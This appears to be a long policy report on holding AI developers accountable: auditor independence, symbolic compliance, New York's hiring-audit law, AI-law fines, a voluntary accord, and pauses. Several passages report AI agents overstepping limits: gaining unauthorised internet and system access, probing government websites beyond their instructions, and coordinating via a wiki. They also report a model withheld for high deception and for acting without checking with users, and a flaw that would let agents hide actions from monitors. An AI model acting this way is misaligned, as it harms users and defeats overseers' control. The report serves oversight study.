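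Assigning reviewers at random is harder for AI than for factories because only a few organisations can assess a leading AI model in depth. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that took the same measurements in the same way. An independent body could still choose among the few AI reviewers, and let a developer object only on grounds such as security or a conflict of interest. The developer would also need a legal duty to give the chosen reviewer access, since otherwise it could keep refusing reviewers until it got one it liked.

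A fixed term would have protected CAISSI's director from dismissal within days if the law had also limited the reasons for removal, but it would not have protected the centre's budget. Long, non-renewable terms are probably better for independence than short ones, because reviewers near the end of a renewable term have to think about who decides whether they get another. Anthropic's one-year terms are less of a threat to independence than their length suggests, since the trustees themselves vote on who serves next, though a trustee who displeased the others could lose their seat within a year.

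Rotation has a poor record when the company still chooses the next reviewer. Gujarat's auditors misreported widely despite the three-year limit, because the next auditor also had to win the plant's business. Supervision of the American banks became more lenient when the two examiners began taking turns instead of both examining a bank in every period. In AI, each new team would also have to spend weeks learning how a developer's systems work, so it makes more sense to replace team members one at a time than to replace the whole organisation.

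A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of a model. This would work well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether an attack gets past a safeguard, but less well for judging whether a model might resist human control, because two careful evaluators could disagree. If they were paid for agreeing, they might learn to guess what the other team would write.

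None of these remedies guarantees future access, which is the main thing embedded evaluators still need from developers. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, so both organisations will probably be writing up their findings around the time OpenAI considers whether to invite them back. A contract for several years of access would remove much of the pressure to soften those findings, provided the developer could end it for a security breach but not for an unfavourable report.

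## What happens after a finding

A reviewer with secure funding and access can report a serious flaw and still see nothing change, because the repair is up to the developer. Developers usually fix a flaw only if ignoring it would hurt them more than fixing it, or if their own staff already wanted it fixed.

### From a finding to a change

A finding can lead to change through publication, a duty to respond, a fine, loss of access to a market, or a repeat inspection. Publication relies on customers, investors or employees to put pressure on the company. This works only if they understand the finding, care about it, and have something the company wants.

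A duty to respond makes it harder for the recipient to stay silent. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations to the department in writing within 90 days. The board has long said that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, but this figure is self-reported, and an agency can keep its adoption rate high by not asking for anything very expensive.

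Fines and loss of market access work more directly. A rich company may decide to pay a fine as a one-off cost, but a company barred from a market keeps losing revenue until it satisfies the regulator.

A repeat inspection checks whether the repair worked, but it may achieve little without the threat of a penalty. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories in Gujarat, but compliance rose only slightly. By their account, the extra, randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves, and the regulator reserved serious penalties for extreme cases. An AI developer that faced twice as many tests, but no consequence for failing most of them, might not change much either.

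### Symbolic compliance

Companies can also create something that only looks like a response to a rule or finding. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, but keep those structures separate from daily work. A planning department may produce plans that nobody uses, yet banks and officials treat the organisation as well run because it has such a department.

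Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, applied this idea to American civil rights law, using a survey of 346 organisations. The law banned discrimination at work but barely specified what employers had to do about it. Many employers set up anti-discrimination offices and wrote rules, which showed that they were paying attention but did not necessarily change whom they hired. Edelman's later research found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law meant.

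Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible form of a rule without changing the underlying work. Managers may do this in good faith, believing that a new committee has solved the problem. A symbolic office can also become a real one if the people hired to run it take the job seriously and push for more.

The best way to tell symbolic compliance from real change is to measure the outcome a structure is meant to improve. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, did this for 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management. The broadest gains came when workplaces made particular people or committees responsible for progress.

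In AI, the relevant outcome may be secret or too rare to count. Observers can then look for a changed decision that cost the company something. The heavy use of computing power in OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra suggests that the company wasn't only trying to look careful. Cost is imperfect evidence, though, since a company can also spend a lot on paperwork.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity:

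impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In discrimination cases, lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

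For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

These numbers don't prove that most of the employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to the software, 40% to an interview and 20% to experience can therefore say that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to publish that judgement.

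An outsider who finds no posted audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no covered tool. If only 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 92% of those that had to post an audit did so. If half used them, 9% did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

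Even when an audit is posted, the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An audit can omit some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. This isn't surprising, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department had itself checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible instances. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected three-quarters of them.

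Hardly anyone was looking for violations, and those who did look had no list of covered tools to check against. These were bigger weaknesses than the size of the fines. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, but each day can count separately, so an employer that broke the law for a full year could owe more than $500,000.

### Facial analysis companies named in an audit

Three facial analysis companies changed much more after an audit that no law required. In 2018, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and they named the companies. They tested the software on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six countries. It made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

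Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
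| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's error rate in 2018 was still close to the worst results from the first audit, which suggests that the industry as a whole had not solved the problem by then.

The comparison is limited because the first audit has no figures for Amazon or Kairos. If Amazon's error rate had fallen from 50% to 31%, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft did, without the publicity. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, so some of the gain may not have carried over to other faces. Still, the named companies' error rates fell sharply soon after they saw their results, so the audit probably caused a good part of the drop.

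The researchers avoided the hiring law's central problem because they chose which companies to test and could use the software like any customer. They also scored each product, so journalists could compare it with its rivals. Fixing the problem made the products better, so the companies had little reason to resist. Reviewers of advanced AI often lack these advantages. They need permission to test an unreleased model, and a fix such as a stricter safeguard may annoy paying customers. Naming a company doesn't always work quickly either. Amazon first responded publicly to the 2019 paper by disputing its method.

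### Penalties under AI laws

The main laws on advanced models now carry these maximum fines:

| Law | Enforceable from | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

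Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). New York cut its maximum fines, originally $10 million and $30 million, before its law took effect.

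Suppose a developer's own framework requires a delay that would cost it 30 million dollars or euros. If California proved five violations, the fines would total at most $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would break the framework even if it was certain to be caught. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so following the rules would be cheaper if the chance of the maximum fine was above 5%.

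Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German trade article, sets out the European Commission's powers. A case could proceed roughly like this:

1. The Commission requests documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model, or has others do so, and can demand access.
3. It normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding.
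4. It can order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
5. It can fine the provider for breaking the rules.

The Commission can also impose fines for refusing access or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers. Without these fines, a company with something to hide would do best by obstructing the investigation.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, part of the Commission, sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained these powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, the access they gave outside evaluators, and how they dealt with outside safety recommendations. The last question is unusual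 because it lets a regulator that can fine companies ask how they responded to findings from outsiders who have no power over them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen. By then, OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The spokesman would not say when the Commission received the report, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported the incident in time.

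California has gone further and sued OpenAI. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It filed the lawsuit in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

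The lawsuit could matter more than you would expect from SB 53's fines. It accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a legal doctrine that states have used against polluters and makers of lead paint. A California court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it, so a judge could in principle require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Such an order would directly influence development, but it would come long after the incident, and the judge may know less about testing AI than any of the reviewers.

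### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy advanced models:

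1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
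4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

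The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
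| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance with the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary. The accord sets no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise about the board is even weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet. Faisal's (2026) *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* reports that the companies and the White House have not defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls are supposed to monitor.

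The order of the deadlines is a problem too. Auditors could start work a month before the companies settle the standards that auditors should check. The board committees may meet before any audit is complete, so their first review of compliance would depend largely on what management told them.

A company could meet all five deadlines without changing its training runs, by appointing a team, signing a contract with an auditor of its choice, publishing a roadmap, writing standards and holding a meeting. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Most of New York's employers, who had a similar freedom, published nothing.

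But the accord has one advantage over the hiring law because everyone knows which six companies it covers. If one of them has not named an auditor by January 1, it will be clear that the company was required to. The accord also requires companies to fix the problems that reviewers find, which many schemes do not. It sets no date for those repairs, and one would be more useful than any of the five dates agreed so far. The companies may still add one, since it is reasonable to hire auditors before deciding how long they need.

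The task force could also tighten the arrangement. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the period began that day, it ends on February 12, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force has also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The penalty is unclear, but the administration doesn't need the accord to punish a company, as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed.

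### Do public promises with dates work?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that a deadline makes a broken promise visible, and that companies will make some effort to avoid the embarrassment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published theirs that February, which suggests that the deadline had an effect.

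Other signatories missed the deadline. METR lists twelve developers with published frameworks, so about 60% of the 20 signatories kept the promise at some point. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months, but it did not publish the final version until August. Critics noticed the delay, but the company does not seem to have suffered much for it.

The earlier White House commitments are a closer comparison. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The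 average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The public could not tell them apart from companies that had done nothing, so good security could not improve their reputations.

Concern for their reputation seems likely to make companies hire auditors, since hiring one costs very little compared with training a model and anyone can check whether it has happened. It is much less likely to make them delay a valuable model because of what an auditor finds, since a delay would cost far more and the public might never hear of the finding. Companies could increase the pressure to act on findings by publishing what each auditor will examine, when it will finish, and later how many of its findings remain unresolved.

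Public promises can also have unintended legal force. A company that announces an independent audit and then prevents the auditor from doing the work may have deceived its customers, and California is already suing OpenAI over its safety claims. The legal risk could make companies keep their promises, but it could also lead their lawyers to make future promises too vague to enforce.

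## One-off and untargeted interventions compared

The companies that signed the White House Accord at least agreed on some dates and on who should check their work. Campaigners, regulators, employees and managers have also intervened in AI development without any such arrangement, for example by publishing a letter, issuing an emergency order or stopping work for a few days. Four well-known cases differ widely in how quickly they worked and how long their effects lasted:

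| Intervention | Aim | Time to first effect | Main result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause, 2023 | Every developer training models beyond GPT-4 | No direct effect visible | No leading developer announced a pause | – |
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | One company's use of personal data | About a day | New privacy notices, opt-outs and an age check | Ban: four weeks; the changes outlasted it |
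| Google employees' protest, 2018 | One military contract | About two months | Google left the project and promised not to build AI weapons | Pledge: six years and eight months |
| OpenAI's second training pause, 2026 | Training of its latest models | Hours after a public disclosure | No internet access during training, and security repairs | Pause: six days |

### The letter asking for a six-month pause

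The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

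No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next model, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed.

No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but this was more likely because rivals needed longer to catch up than because they complied. Google's work on Gemini shows that at least one of them kept trying.

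The letter gave no developer a reason to pause first. Pausing alone would have put a company up to six months behind its rivals, and companies that ignored the letter lost only some goodwill. The letter was also only partly targeted. It described a type of training run but did not single out a developer, and the risks it mentioned ranged from propaganda to the loss of control over civilisation.

The letter's indirect influence may have been greater. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded publicly that they shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI. The final Act contains such rules. However, EU governments had already proposed some provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022, and the success of ChatGPT was also pushing legislators toward such rules. The letter probably helped draw attention to the issue, but nobody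 can say how different the law would have been without it.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a similar appeal in 2026, asking industry and government to pace frontier development jointly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. This letter has a better chance of influencing developers because its signatories do the development work and are hard to replace. But it doesn't bind any company to slow down.

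### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster than a legislature could have. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages.

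In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after publishing clearer information about training data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, offering a way to delete inaccurate information about them, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

The ban clearly sped up some of these changes, because they matched the authority's list and OpenAI made them before the deadline. The ban's role is less clear for another change, a setting that let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told reporters that the setting came from months of earlier work. She had a reason to play down the regulator's influence, but she may have been right.

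The ban changed the product and the data available for later training much more than it changed the existing model. OpenAI did not have to retrain GPT-4. It told the authority that it could not yet correct the model's false statements about people, so it offered deletion instead.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose, as did use of one such tool, Tor.

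The 50% figure is hard to believe as an effect of losing ChatGPT. If a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using it and all of them had stopped working, total output would have fallen by only 25%. A fall of 50% would have required at least half of them to depend on a product that was four months old.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The only finding the two papers share is that the ban had short-term effects on programmers, and for some programmers they report effects in opposite directions. The ban influenced OpenAI regardless of how many Italians got around it, because OpenAI wanted lawful access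 to the Italian market and perhaps feared that other European regulators would copy the order.

The ban was ad hoc in that no rule required it, but the authority relied on the EU's existing data protection law. It could also check OpenAI's changes and act again if they proved inadequate. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over the same episode, which OpenAI challenged. The pause letter had called for much more a few days before the ban, but it had no legal power behind it.

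### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google's employees had no legal power over the company either, but they won a larger concession than Italy did. In 2018 they learned that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone footage. More than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

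The letter became public in early April. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year, and published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The protest succeeded partly because its demand was specific and cheap to meet. The contract was worth only about $9 million, according to Google's executives, so losing it would have hurt the company less than losing thousands of skilled engineers.

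The pledge then began to work like a standing rule. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Employees did not need to win a second campaign. But the protest had much less influence on military AI as a whole, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

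Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The promises had depended on staff being willing and able to punish the company for breaking them, and staff were in a weaker position by then. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

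Even so, the pledge lasted six years and eight months, while Anthropic's general commitment to pause, which it wrote into a formal safety framework, lasted less than two and a half years. Two examples cannot establish a pattern, but they give reason not to assume that a commitment lasts longer because it belongs to an elaborate framework. Management at both Google and Anthropic could rewrite their own company's promise, and did so after competition made it more expensive to keep.

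### OpenAI's two training pauses

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work twice in about three months, although no outside body had ordered it to. These pauses are hard to explain if only lasting structures change what developers do.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed that pause on August 18 but did not say when it had begun. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety concerns.

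The second pause came on September 25, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

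Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the second pause to a research model's use of a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Both events may have contributed. If the September failure was decisive, OpenAI's own monitoring led to the pause. If the disclosure of the summer's events was decisive, the pause may have depended on publicity, and a similar problem that stayed secret might not lead to one.

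Public information about the pauses, and about the model that OpenAI withheld a few days after the second one began, has large gaps:

| | Summer pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Not public | Not public | Not public, but researchers had raised concerns |
| Under what rule | Partly the Critical tier in OpenAI's framework | No rule cited | An unspecified safety "bar" |
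| When work resumed | After two weeks for some training, later for the largest runs | October 1 | OpenAI released a successor in November |
| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a rule for pausing after alerts | No internet access, and repairs to newly found flaws | Not public |

OpenAI's August announcements are signed only with the company's name. The leadership probably ordered the summer pause, since it makes the final decisions under the company's framework. Outsiders don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause or whether anyone on the board asked for it.

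The framework's rule about halting development at the Critical tier explains why OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August. But it doesn't explain the restrictions OpenAI had already imposed after the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra. It explains the September pause even less well, because the framework's tiers depend on what a model can do, and this pause followed things models had actually done. Managers could respond to a situation their rule didn't cover, which is an advantage of ad hoc action.

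Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had dropped its general commitment to pause in February. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The company then paused some of its work and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by September 1, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

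OpenAI, which had a rule about halting, and Anthropic, which had no firm rule, both paused after similar incidents. This suggests that the incidents and the publicity mattered more than the wording of either company's framework. The rule may still have made OpenAI's pause longer or broader, but Anthropic has said too little about the length of its own pause to test this.

### What the pauses left behind

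OpenAI's summer pause led to a standing rule about when to pause. The company's monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

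This rule should be faster than ad hoc action, which people often prefer for its speed. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not restrict its research until July. Under the new rule, a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. The rule is useless if the monitors miss the activity, and the word "expects" leaves the teams some discretion. But the company took until July because people failed to understand what they were seeing, and under the new rule they should stop while they are still unsure.

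The monitoring may also slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did, even though the pause made headlines and people outside the company wouldn't notice the monitoring from day to day. If monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, a fixed number of chips can do only 83% as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, that is a loss of nearly nine weeks, compared with two weeks for the pause. The loss of research time may be smaller, because OpenAI can buy more chips and the estimate applies only to monitored work.

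The first round of changes did not solve the problem. On August 18, OpenAI said it had added more controls to separate risky work from the internet and was still putting stronger security requirements in place. The research model gained its limited internet access the following month. OpenAI says it contained this incident, so the monitoring may have helped even though the isolation failed.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on October 1. This was a tougher test than reviewing the security plans, but OpenAI set the test, judged the result and decided when to restart. It didn't announce the restart until October 23.

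Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that they had not verified the repairs. Because the pause was voluntary, OpenAI could resume training whenever it was satisfied, whereas a standing rule could have required an outside check first.

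A voluntary pause also puts a developer at a greater disadvantage if competitors don't join in. Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance, argued that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down alone. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A company in OpenAI's position can afford two weeks and six days. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer will accept a short, expensive delay after an alarming incident, but they don't show whether it would accept a six-month one.

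### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI announced on September 28 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press described this as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and would now not release it at all. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

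OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The delay's effect on the product is harder to establish than its length. Engineers may have retrained GPT-6.1 to behave better and given it a new number, or GPT-6.2 may already have been due in November. Comparing both versions' results on the same deception tests would help to distinguish these possibilities.

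Several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout but disliked the way it was made. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that "such choices should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". Barez also wanted a way to find out how the company had decided. Without that, other developers cannot learn what safety standard OpenAI used, and outsiders cannot tell whether it applies the same standard to its next model.

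### Inspecting at random

The cases so far involve pressure on particular companies or types of work. The best evidence on untargeted scrutiny, which is spread across everyone, comes from *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). It found that doubling inspections at random barely raised compliance among factories in Gujarat.

To find out how much the random assignment mattered, the researchers modeled how the regulator chose which factories to visit, using the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. When the regulator could choose, it concentrated heavily on suspected polluters. Half of the factories got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

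An example shows how a gap this large can arise. Suppose 10% of factories are extreme polluters, and an inspection cuts pollution by 10 units at one of these and by 1 unit anywhere else. A random inspection cuts pollution by 1.9 units on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1). If the regulator can direct half of its inspections to extreme polluters, the average rises to 5.5 units, or 2.9 times as much.

The weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from a randomised experiment, but the threefold difference is less certain because it depends on the model. It also depends on a regulator that can recognise likely polluters and wants to find them, since a captured regulator could use the same discretion to avoid them.

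Random checks can still work when every result has a consequence. In the separate Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, a successful system combined repeat visits to check a random fifth of readings with pay that depended on each auditor's accuracy. Most of the extra factory inspections had no comparable consequence.

AI developers and regulators may also be worse at choosing targets than Gujarat's inspectors were. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. This may be one reason its agents' activity went unnoticed for so long. Some random checks are useful when nobody knows where the next problem will appear.

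With the numbers from the example above, a regulator that assigned 10% of its inspections at random and targeted the rest would achieve 5.14 units per inspection, about 7% less than with full targeting. That loss seems worth accepting to discover dangerous sites that the regulator had wrongly thought safe. An AI regulator could similarly choose most models for review by their capabilities or past incidents, and a few at random.

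### How one-off rules become permanent

Rosenbacke and colleagues studied fifty older mechanisms for controlling people and organisations, including football referees and the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. They found that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. People added more rules later, in response to problems the first one revealed.

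If this is right, many structures began as something close to an ad hoc intervention. OpenAI once paused without a rule requiring it to, and its rule about pausing after alerts grew out of that pause. The US government may be following a similar path. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American AI company, while it was still building its framework for testing models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said it wanted a more sustainable approach for future releases. An improvised intervention can therefore make even the company it restricts want a predictable rule.

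The fifty mechanisms are mostly ones that survived, so the finding doesn't show that single rules usually grow into lasting structures. Suppose organisations adopted 1,000 single rules, of which 48 lasted, and set up 10 systems that were complete from the start, of which 2 lasted. Then 96% of the surviving mechanisms would have started as a single rule, even though only 4.8% of single rules survived, compared with 20% of complete systems. To compare the two approaches, researchers would also need to count abandoned rules, such as Google's weapons pledge.

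Rosenbacke and colleagues also chose and classified the mechanisms themselves, in a paper that urges AI companies to begin with one small step. At least one of their examples needed more than one party from the start. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, and neither would have gained much by being the only one to admit inspectors.

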